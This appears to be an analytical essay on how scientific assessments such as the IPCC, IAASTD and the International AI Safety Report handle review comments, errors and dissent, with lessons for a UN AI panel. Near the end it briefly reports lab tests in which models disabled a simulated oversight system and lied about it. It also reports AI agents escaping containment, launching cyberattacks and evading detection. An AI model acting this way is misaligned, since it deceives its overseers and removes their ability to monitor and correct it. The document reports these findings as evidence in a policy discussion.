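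The error attracted wide attention only in November 2009, when Cogley looked up the sources during a discussion of a new glacier study. By then the panel's chairman had repeated the claim. In January 2010, almost three years after publication, the panel expressed regret that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence (IPCC 2010). Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”* reports that the next assessment projected the glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68% with 3.7°C.

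The published review comments show that reviewers had challenged the claim, although MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reported that they had not. Without those comments, the panel might have concluded that it needed more reviewers, when it needed to act on the objections it already had.

### What the InterAcademy Council found and what changed

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures. A committee of twelve took evidence from more than 400 people. In its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), the committee judged the process successful overall but found several weaknesses.

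Reviewers sent about 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, and authors working to tight deadlines did not always consider them carefully. Review editors did not always ask why authors had rejected a comment. They were not fully independent either, because the scientists who ran each working group chose its review editors. Researchers in developing countries complained that their governments did not always nominate the best scientists, either because officials did not know them or for political reasons. Several people suggested finding authors through academies, learned societies and universities, which would let research networks propose authors without going through the government officials who handle nominations.

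IPCC (2012) announced that the panel had adopted most of the council's recommendations. The table compares some of them with what happened, based on the decisions recorded in IPCC (2011) and on later practice.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Review editors should use their full authority | The panel issued new guidance and allowed up to four editors per chapter |
| Governments should comment in writing before the approval session | The panel wrote this into its rules |
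| The panel should tighten its rules on sources without peer review | Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and authors may not use blogs |
| A small committee should act for the panel between its meetings | The panel created one |
| Authors should answer the main issues in detail and skip editorial comments | Authors of the 2021 report still had to answer every comment |

The panel also limited its leaders to one term in the same post and introduced a conflict-of-interest policy. A committee was still checking the leaders' annual disclosures under that policy in February 2026, according to IPCC (2026).

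The panel also introduced a protocol for correcting published errors. Anyone can report one to the panel's secretariat. If the people handling the case can't agree, the chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter or in running the assessment. If the dispute continues, the panel can publish a "contested erratum" to tell readers that it is unresolved. The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so it does not apply to findings that new research has made outdated. An AI panel would need a separate way to update those findings, since they will probably outnumber its mistakes.

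The panel did not make its review editors fully independent. Under the 2013 rules, the leaders of each working group still choose them, normally one from among themselves and one from outside. The InterAcademy Council had suggested that a separate group could oversee the review, but acknowledged that it was unclear which scientific body could take on such a large task. An AI panel's reports would be shorter, which would make the review easier for a separate group to oversee, and a union of academies could appoint the editors.

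### Who sends comments

*Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2022) analysed the reviews of the climate panel's fourth and fifth assessments, published in 2007 and in 2013–14. In every report that listed its reviewers separately, at least 80% of them came from developed countries. Developed countries supplied about 30 reviewers each on average, and developing countries fewer than four. The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada together accounted for around half of the reviewers on physical science and impacts, and a third of those on limiting climate change.

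Participation from developing countries grew between the two assessments. No developing country had supplied more than 15 reviewers for the 2007 report on limiting climate change, but China supplied 30 and India 20 for its successor. Participation also varied by subject. In four chapters of the 2007 report on impacts, developing countries contributed an average of 35% of the comments, but their share ranged from 6% on the second draft of a chapter about key vulnerabilities to 76% on the first draft of the chapter about Latin America.

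The 2021 physical science report had a more varied group of authors. The IPCC reports that 41% of the experts it selected came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition. The comparison is rough because the reviewer figures come from earlier assessments, but there is a plausible reason for the gap. The panel chooses its authors and must consider where they come from, whereas reviewers volunteer, and an open call mostly reaches people with the time, contacts and English to answer it. An AI panel that wants comments from Kenya or Peru will probably have to ask particular people there, and regional research communities could suggest whom to ask.

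Language limits which evidence is used as well as who reviews it. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* estimates that the 2021 report cited only 11 works in languages other than English: four in French, four in Spanish, two in German and one in Portuguese. The report's authors may have read others that they did not cite. The climate panel's rules allow sources in any language but require an English summary or abstract, so somebody must write one for any study that lacks it. Regional networks could write these summaries for an AI panel, for example for Chinese or Arabic studies of how schools use AI.

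Some evidence is not in writing. The InterAcademy Council thought that Indigenous and traditional knowledge could help judge ways to adapt to climate change, but the climate panel relies mainly on published research and does not accept personal communications of scientific results. The biodiversity platform, IPBES, goes further under an approach it adopted in 2017. It holds workshops where its authors meet members of Indigenous peoples and local communities to discuss what an assessment should cover and to hear criticism of its drafts, and it invites communities and their networks to send in material. An AI panel could hold similar meetings with people such as content moderators or village health workers, who may know how an AI system fails in use long before anyone publishes a study.

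### Which parts of a draft get attention

Palutikof and colleagues also found that reviewers commented more on the early sections of each chapter than on the later ones, even with the executive summaries excluded, so some specialised sections near the end may have escaped close review. Reviewers could neglect whole chapters too. One regional chapter in the fifth assessment drew only 391 comments on its first draft, and almost half came from the working group's own support staff.

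One remedy is to assign people to specific pages. *Innovating the IPCC review process*, by van der Veer, Visser and colleagues, describes how the Dutch government recruited PhD students to help review the second draft of that assessment's report on impacts, so that it could cover the entire report in the time allowed. An AI panel could ask universities in several countries to do the same, each taking a different chapter.

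### Which comments change the text

Palutikof and colleagues concluded that the comments made a valuable contribution to the science in the chapters. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group on impacts for the fifth assessment, so he was partly judging his own work. *Peer Review* similarly reports that the first round of comments on the 2021 report dramatically improved the draft, because reviewers pointed out many publications that the authors had not yet considered. A few very active reviewers belonged to no scientific organisation and had published only blog posts or similar material, yet some of them found significant errors. An AI panel that let only established researchers review its drafts would lose this help.

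The same chapter warns that authors may give more weight to comments from senior scientists because reviewers' names are visible. The climate panel considered anonymous review in 2011 but left the choice to its working groups. An AI panel could hide reviewers' names from the authors while showing the review editors both the names and any conflicts of interest. The editors could then judge whether a company was using several reviewers to press the same point.

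Objections to the assumptions behind a passage are less likely to succeed than factual corrections. Many reviewers of the climate panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming were uneasy that it treated one proposed way of removing carbon dioxide from the air, burning plants for energy and storing the gas, as viable on a huge scale. The authors kept that treatment and defended it partly by saying that the panel must not prescribe policy. The UN AI panel has a similar restriction, so its authors could use the same defence when a reviewer questions a chapter's assumptions. Review editors could ask them to state the disputed assumption in the text even if they keep it.

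### Errors that nobody has noticed

The comment files can show how hard people worked and which errors were eventually found, but not how many remain undetected. A report with few known errors may be accurate, or it may have had few careful readers.

One way to learn more is to look for errors after publication, as the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency did for part of the 2007 assessment. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) reports that the agency concluded the panel's key findings still stood, although the summary on impacts emphasised the harmful effects of climate change more than the full report did. The agency's search could also have missed errors.

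A panel can estimate how many errors remain undetected by having two teams check the same chapter separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's errors. If it also caught half of all the errors in the chapter, its 10 errors are half the total, which is about 20. The two teams found 16 different errors between them, which leaves about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the two teams tend to miss the same errors.

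### The cost in years

The climate panel takes about six years to complete an assessment. Authors began meeting in 2018 to write the physical science report that governments approved in August 2021. According to the IPCC, the report covers only research available by 31 January 2021, so its newest evidence was about six months old when it came out. That delay matters little for sea levels, but AI can change a great deal in six months, as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work showed in 2026.

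Much of the delay comes from handling comments. *Peer Review* reports that staff took about four months to prepare and distribute the first draft, wait eight weeks for comments and compile them. The authors had meanwhile rewritten much of the text, so they had to match each comment to a passage that might no longer exist. At that pace, two rounds would take eight months of an AI panel's year before the authors had finished replying. Governments can also add delays. At a session in late 2025, the climate panel's members reached a compromise on the outline of one report but not on the workplan, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

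The InterAcademy Council's own report shows that review can be much quicker. Its committee finished within about four months of being set up, including a review by twelve outside experts in August 2010. The council's co-chairs, who were not on the committee, appointed two monitors to check that it considered every comment. Because the report was far shorter than a climate assessment and covered a narrower question, this method would suit the UN AI panel's thematic briefs better than an annual report covering seven domains. The panel could also use it for the few findings in the annual report that governments are most likely to act on.

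## Assessments in which an agreed text left out disagreement

Besides reviewers' objections to a draft, authors can disagree with one another, and governments can object after the authors have finished. Three well-documented assessments dealt with such disagreement differently. In 2007 the climate panel's authors left a disputed quantity out of a headline figure. In 2014 governments deleted disputed passages from one of the panel's summaries. The organisers of a world agriculture assessment were more open in 2008 and printed governments' objections with the text.

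### Rapid ice loss and the 2007 sea-level range

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica raise sea level when they melt at the surface and when their glaciers flow faster into the ocean. In 2001 the climate panel judged it "very unlikely" that ice loss from West Antarctica would raise sea level substantially during the 21st century. The next year the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce such a collapse or its effect on the glaciers. This gap mattered because West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

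The next report, IPCC (2007), projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions and on the model. This range assumed that the extra ice flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, which added about 3 centimetres. The report also gave two alternatives. If the faster flow was temporary, the total would be 2 centimetres lower. If it increased as the world warmed, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The report said it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three, but its headline range included only the constant rate.

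The authors stated in the heading of the summary's table that the figures excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. In the text, they added that there was "no consensus on their magnitude" and that they could not exclude a larger rise in sea level. But many readers took away only the numbers. RealClimate (2007) describes news articles claiming that the panel had cut its upper estimate from 88 to 59 centimetres. The older figure included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, so the two were not comparable, and the expected rise had hardly changed. The published range had narrowed even though scientists had become less sure about the ice.

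At least one government had tried to prevent this. In the IPCC's *Government Comments on the Final Draft of the SPM*, Germany asked whether a large rise from West Antarctica was still "very unlikely" and wanted the authors to assess the risk in the summary. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who wrote the RealClimate article, was in the German delegation when governments met in Paris to approve the text. The delegation proposed removing the ice-flow estimate from the table so that readers could see exactly what the range covered. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The delegation also failed to get a warning into the summary that the models underestimated past sea-level rise. For 1961 to 2003, the modelled rise was 1.2 millimetres a year and the measured rise was 1.8.

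Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the panel's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then focused on the printed numbers. They thought governments now needed to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had worked on the 2007 report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that several of these statements were misleading, and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers notice a number in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications around it. The two sides agreed on what the summary contained, and the news coverage supports Oppenheimer and colleagues on how people read it.

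The new observations were the main reason the authors did not give a number, and changes to the writing teams and the division of chapters made the problem harder. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and studied the panel's documents. According to the passages quoted in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, the interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, so the evidence does not support pressure as the explanation for the omission. Other authors in the same assessment published a spread when they could not agree. For example, those who estimated how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles showed the full range of plausible answers.

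Curry, a climate scientist, blames overconfidence in the 2001 report and the 2007 authors' failure to explain clearly why they had become less certain. This explanation fits the interviews. An AI panel could therefore forbid any pressure on its members and still publish a misleading range. A safer rule would require authors who cannot agree on a number to print the numbers they considered in the same table as the headline figure.

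### How the climate panel put the missing risk back

Oppenheimer and colleagues had pointed out, in passages reproduced by Grist, that the panel could have used expert elicitation where the models failed. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the best-known ice-sheet elicitation in 2019, with 22 specialists. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later reworking of an ice-sheet elicitation, gives an example of the questions specialists answer. They had to assume 5°C of warming by 2100 and give low, middle and high estimates of how much snowfall, meltwater and ice discharge in Greenland would each contribute to sea level. The organisers weighted the specialists' answers according to how they did on test questions, as in Cooke's method.

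The specialists Bamber and colleagues consulted gave a median estimate of 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100 with 5°C of warming, and a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. With 2°C of warming, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. Adding the expansion of warmer water and the melting of other glaciers brought the 95th percentile for the 5°C case above two metres, more than three times the top of the 2007 range.

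The climate panel's treatment of the problem changed gradually.

| Report | Main range | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm by the 2090s | A caveat in the text: 10–20 cm more, or possibly a larger rise |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm by 2100 | A caveat in the text: several tenths of a metre more if parts of the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm by 2100 | A separate line on the chart, and a statement that the panel could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m |

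These ranges are for each report's highest-emission scenario. The scenarios, baselines and statistical definitions differ between reports, so the table is a better guide to how each report presented the risk than to how much the forecasts rose.

The 2021 report did not use the specialists' estimates as its main range. It combined them with other evidence, including a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and showed the result as a dashed line labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact". A town planning a cheap sea wall can use the main range, while a government choosing a site for a nuclear power station can plan for the dashed line. The chart shows both, so neither has to search the text for a caveat.

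The higher line may be too high. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) reports modelling from Dartmouth College in which a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century was highly unlikely. Because the panel kept its least certain evidence separate in 2021, it can revise that line without changing the main range. An AI panel could use the same layout for the possibility that AI suddenly speeds up its own development. It could print a main forecast that most members accept and, beside it, a second line for the faster case, with a confidence level and the members' reasons for expecting or doubting it. Some readers would probably still quote the more alarming line as a forecast.

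### How governments approve a summary line by line

A session to approve one of the climate panel's summaries usually takes most of a week and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A scientist who leads the working group puts a sentence on a screen, and any delegation can object or propose different words.
2. The authors, who are in the room, explain the evidence and say whether the proposed wording fits the chapters.
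3. If delegations cannot agree, a smaller group of delegates and authors negotiates the passage and brings back a new version.
4. The chair closes the passage when nobody objects any longer.
5. Once the summary is finished, governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating its sentences.

The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments cannot reverse a finding. But a delegation can block a true sentence until the others agree to weaken or delete it. If each of 100 delegations had a 1% chance of insisting on a deletion, and they decided independently, at least one would insist 63% of the time. Delegations don't decide independently, but the calculation shows how easily a sentence that nearly everyone accepts can be blocked.

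Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the climate panel's summary on limiting climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter afterwards. Delegates deleted almost three-quarters of the section on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headings. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed. Stavins suggested that policymakers had ended up writing a summary that was meant to inform them.

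Governments also removed figures and text that grouped countries by income. The figures showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Some developing countries feared that others would use this to demand more from them in the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement.

David Victor and colleagues later regretted in *Science* that the deletions had removed information policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash and colleagues replied there that the choice of categories itself has political effects. For example, a chart of current emissions by income group draws attention away from each country's past and per-person emissions. On this view, the delegates had noticed a value judgement that the report had presented as plain data. The panel could have kept the disputed chart and printed a second one beside it with a different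 grouping. Deleting the chart gave readers less information about both emissions and the dispute.

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it commits governments to the findings. A minister whose delegation has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later as the work of foreign scientists. The chapters also remain intact. The figures that governments removed in Berlin stayed in the longer technical summary. However, few ministers read a technical summary, so keeping the figures there preserves the scientific record but does less for people who read only the short summary.

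Berlin was also unusual. In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the panel's summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, by 17% to 53%. Governments often asked for additions or clearer wording. Large cuts were exceptions, associated with politically sensitive subjects and failures to agree. In 2007 Germany requested changes that would have made the sea-level findings more informative, but the authors resisted them.

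The climate panel's rules offer an alternative to deletion. If governments cannot reach consensus when approving a report, the panel must explain the differing views and record them on request. Delegations seldom use this option, perhaps because objectors would rather have a sentence deleted than be named beside it. Governments do not approve the UN AI panel's findings, so the panel avoids such deletions, but governments are also freer to ignore the findings.

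### The dispute over the next climate reports

The need for consensus can delay an assessment as well as weaken its wording. By October 2026, governments had failed at six consecutive meetings to agree when the climate panel should publish its next three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Authors were already drafting them. Many governments want all three finished by late 2028, when the next five-yearly review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement ends.

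In *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, Basu (2026) describes a disagreement over when the IPCC should publish its reports. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want them in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists those four.

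| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the review ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest options only the physical science report would be ready in time. Under those options, the impacts and mitigation reports could still inform the political decisions at the end of the year. Under option 3, governments would make those decisions before seeing either one.

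It is hard to tell a sincere concern for rigour from a wish to keep inconvenient findings out of the review. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and records of earlier reviews show that authors handle comments poorly when they are short of time. But some of the poorest countries, which would find a rushed review especially hard, also want the earlier date. Either camp can block a decision, whatever its motives.

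The dispute spread to the budget because some delegations thought certain spending plans favoured one timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The December meeting was online, and more than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could take part. If delegations can't connect, a decision can pass by consensus without anyone hearing their objections.

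### Printed reservations in the 2008 agriculture assessment

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) examined how research could reduce hunger and poverty without damaging the environment. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, and about 400 experts wrote it. Like the climate panel, it needed governments' approval for its summaries. But when governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008, any that disputed a passage could let it stand and have their reservations printed with it.

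Fifty-eight governments approved the summary of the main synthesis report. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it, and an annex contains a statement from each. Australia could not agree with all of the report's claims and options. Canada wanted more balanced and objective analysis of some of them, and the United States had substantive concerns about every report in the series. All three still called the work a useful or valuable contribution.

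Other reservations concerned specific passages. China and the United States did not consider the section on biotechnology balanced and comprehensive. Britain, which approved the summary, noted that "food sovereignty" had no internationally agreed definition. Readers could therefore see which governments objected and to what, and the majority could keep its text. Similar objections in Berlin six years later led to deletions.

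The annex was less useful as a guide to the science. China and the United States objected that the biotechnology section was unbalanced, but their reservation did not list the missing studies. Because the objections came from governments, they did not show how far the 400 experts disagreed. The annex also lacked the views of the seed and pesticide companies Monsanto and Syngenta, which had withdrawn before the final meeting because they disliked how the drafts treated genetically modified crops.

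It is uncertain whether the reservations helped or hurt the assessment's use. Campaigners for small-scale farming have cited it for years, but no second global edition has followed, and the reservations gave three rich farm-exporting countries an official reason to set it aside. Those countries might have ignored it anyway, because they disliked its doubts about biotechnology and free trade. Recording the reservations in an annex probably saved the text without winning these governments over, since they might otherwise have blocked the summary or had the biotechnology section removed.

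An AI panel could improve on this format by asking each dissenting member to identify the sentence they dispute, propose other wording and cite evidence for it. This would avoid hiding disagreement in the way Beatty found among the radiation geneticists, and a later panel could check whether the dissenter had been right.

### Whether scientists lean towards caution

The 2007 episode may be part of a wider pattern. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons between projections and later observations and found that the climate panel had underestimated effects of warming more often than it had overestimated them. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and moderation make scientists more reluctant to predict alarming outcomes than mild ones.

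Hansen (2007) had described a similar reluctance from his own experience. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that colleagues who called the warning alarmist seemed more authoritative to others. Assessments of the ozone layer are another example. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, those from before 1985 generally played down the possibility that important chemical reactions were missing from their models. Scientists then reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and those reactions turned out to explain it.

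These examples are not fully independent. Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer wrote the study of the 2007 sea-level episode and were also Brysse's three co-authors. West Antarctica was one of the main cases in their joint paper, so it can't count both as a case study and as separate support for the general claim.

Other evidence points the other way. The Himalayan glacier claim was far too alarming, and the Dutch review of the 2007 assessment found that the summary on impacts emphasised harm more than the full report did. The panel's record on sea level is mixed. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared its mid-1990s projections with satellite measurements. The panel had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. The panel had underestimated the ice sheets' share by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors partly offset this one.

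Caution seems most likely where scientists have observed a process but cannot yet model it, as with the ice. Authors who refuse to publish a number without a model will leave the process out, and if it can only make matters worse, their range will be too low. This bias comes from the method and could occur even if no author were timid. If the missing process could reduce the harm, the same rule would make the estimate too high. For example, an AI panel that counted only measured job losses could miss both a coming surge in automation and the new jobs that AI might create.

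Famous cases can show how an omission happens, but not how often. People remember the 2007 range because the missing quantity mattered and critics wrote about it. Suppose a panel leaves a disputed possibility out of 40 findings, and ten later prove too mild, ten too alarming and 20 about right. If critics write papers only about the ten that were too mild, their readers will conclude that consensus always understates danger, although the panel had no such bias. The cases also cannot show what a different procedure would have produced, because nobody repeated the same assessment using one.

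Researchers could test the claim more fairly by choosing findings at random from old assessments and comparing each with what later happened. They would also need to know what the authors believed at the time, because an accurate finding may still have hidden deep disagreement. The climate panel's files contain drafts and comments but not each author's private estimate. A new panel could collect those estimates before drafting begins and release them anonymously a few years later, so that others could compare them with the published text and the outcome.

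## How the International AI Safety Report consults experts

Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the AI Safety Report, decides its final wording, so a government that objects to a sentence can only try to persuade him. In the climate panel, a government can keep a sentence it objects to out of the summary.

### Who can comment, change the text or block it

The rules appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. The table combines these rules with the credits in the 2026 report.

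| Role | Who chooses them | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government chose Bengio | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
| Writers | The chair | Draft and revise |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Advise the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations name one member each | Comments on drafts and can have its members' dissent printed |
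| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, supply the staff | Collates the panel's comments and coordinates edits |
| Companies and civil society groups | The rules do not mention them | Comment on a draft |

The advisory panel must meet at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus, and if they fail, he decides. Members then see a near-final draft. They can't block a sentence, but they can ask for any remaining disagreement to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't offer this option to the writers, senior advisers or outside reviewers, so a scientist who drafted a chapter has no formal way to dissent from it, while a government's nominee to the panel does.

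### How the consultation grew

| Edition | Experts | Writing team | Advisory panel | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 17 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | A few organisations based in Britain |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | The same, plus the OECD | 19 civil society groups and 14 companies |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and about 70 individuals |

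The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out six months after the Bletchley summit. Bengio excluded input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but the exclusion did not cover governments' nominees, and Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, an executive at Sony. In a closing note, Bengio acknowledged that companies also do research on AI's risks, and invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

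Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu then reviewed the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 report, but Zhipu was no longer among them, and no other Chinese developer replaced it.

The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out eight weeks later, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note under his own name, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments.

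Smaller teams then wrote two short updates with the main title *International AI Safety Report 2025* (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The October update covered new capabilities, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. Both stated that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". This phrase, which also appears in the 2026 report, makes it harder to read a government's nomination as an endorsement.

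For the 2026 report, outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and the companies and civil society groups then read a combined draft. A specialist could therefore correct a section before the wider group saw it.

### One recorded dissenter and one missing country

The interim report's "Differing views" section contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In one, he called the report's general tone excessively negative. He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. In the other, he asked future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to discuss regulation as well as technical fixes. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

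The interim report contains no direct reply, though Bengio wrote in his closing note that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. The opening pages of the first full report were slightly more positive about AI, stating that most of the time and in most applications, it helps people and organisations to be more effective. It is unclear whether Seoighe's note prompted that sentence.

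He also made a request about human rights, but the 2026 report leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN AI panel's. That panel's preliminary report covers "human rights, information and democracy", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 reports show no section for differing views, though the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. If the other panel members recorded no dissent, they may have agreed with the text or thought a printed objection was not worth the trouble.

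The United States had a nominee for the first two editions. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, still names a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 report does not list the United States among its panel's countries. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content. At the time, it was also leaving international arrangements, including the World Health Organization.

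The published rules do not call for governments to sign anything, so the only sign of this decision in the 2026 report is a missing name. The report describes its panel as having nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, since the panel has nominees from 29 countries and three organisations, but a quick reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries and miss that the country where most leading AI developers are based had left.

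### How the 2026 report describes two disputes

The rules require each edition to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. Loss of control and AI's effect on jobs are two of the most disputed subjects in the 2026 report, and its writers handled them differently.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They write that some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

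The section then discusses each of these points, mostly with laboratory evidence. In one test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and gave false answers when asked about it. The section adds that models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

A reader therefore learns why experts disagree, but not how many hold each view. The section cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposing view, and it gives no probabilities. "Some" and "others" could describe an even split or a few dissenters. Surveys of AI researchers could have supplied rough proportions. The report does use forecasts elsewhere, for AI's future capabilities.

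The section on jobs separates what economists have measured from what they predict. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several others found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among early-career workers but held steady or grew among older workers. These results are compatible because losses in one small group may be too small to show up in a national total.

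The economists' predictions differ much more. Some expect modest effects, while others expect large falls in wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than a person and whether new kinds of work will appear. Linking the predictions to their assumptions is close to Andy Stirling's "plural and conditional" advice. A finance ministry can plan for either case and monitor which assumptions are proving correct. The section on loss of control gives governments less to monitor because it does not name a test result that would narrow the disagreement between the two sides.

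Neither section shows which views the report's own contributors hold. In the first two editions, the experts wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 report, the contributors "differ on some points". None of these statements specifies the questions or points. The milder wording could reflect growing agreement, a narrower scope or a change of writers. Only 13 of the 33 people on the 2026 writing team had also written for the 2025 report.

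The passage on loss of control also soon went out of date. It stated that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for the long periods that loss of control would require. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to evade detection. These incidents changed the evidence within eight months of publication, though they do not settle whether people could permanently lose control of AI.

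### Scope, authors and developers' evidence

The first full report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 report dropped these to focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. Bengio said that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope would complement the UN AI panel's work. He had consulted widely on the change, but as chair he makes the final decision on scope.

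The choice of scope can shift a report's emphasis even if every section is balanced. The section on loss of control took up about 10 of the 96 pages on risks in the 2025 report and about 8 of the 52 in the 2026 report, so its share rose from roughly 10% to 15% even though it became shorter. Someone who shares Seoighe's worry about tone could object to that increase without disputing anything in the text.

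The chair also chooses the writers, and Bengio has strong public views on the dangers of AI. He tries to keep his role as chair separate from his work as a researcher. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he gave some of his opinions as an AI researcher, not as chair. He has also appointed people who disagree with him. For the 2026 report, Sayash Kapoor was a writer and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The two have argued together that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

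The writing team is less geographically varied. Of the 33 writers in 2026, only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, listed an employer clearly outside Europe and North America. Countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia have nominees on the advisory panel, but they comment on a draft others have written. These nominees can object to a claim about their region more easily than get a missing subject added. The climate panel chose a more varied group of authors for its 2021 report.

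Evidence from AI developers is harder to avoid, because they know things about their models and users that nobody else does. For example, the 2026 report's comparison of AI use in different countries relies on Microsoft's data, largely from Windows users. Its figures on emotional attachment to ChatGPT come from OpenAI. Both companies also reviewed the draft, so each could comment on how the writers used its data.

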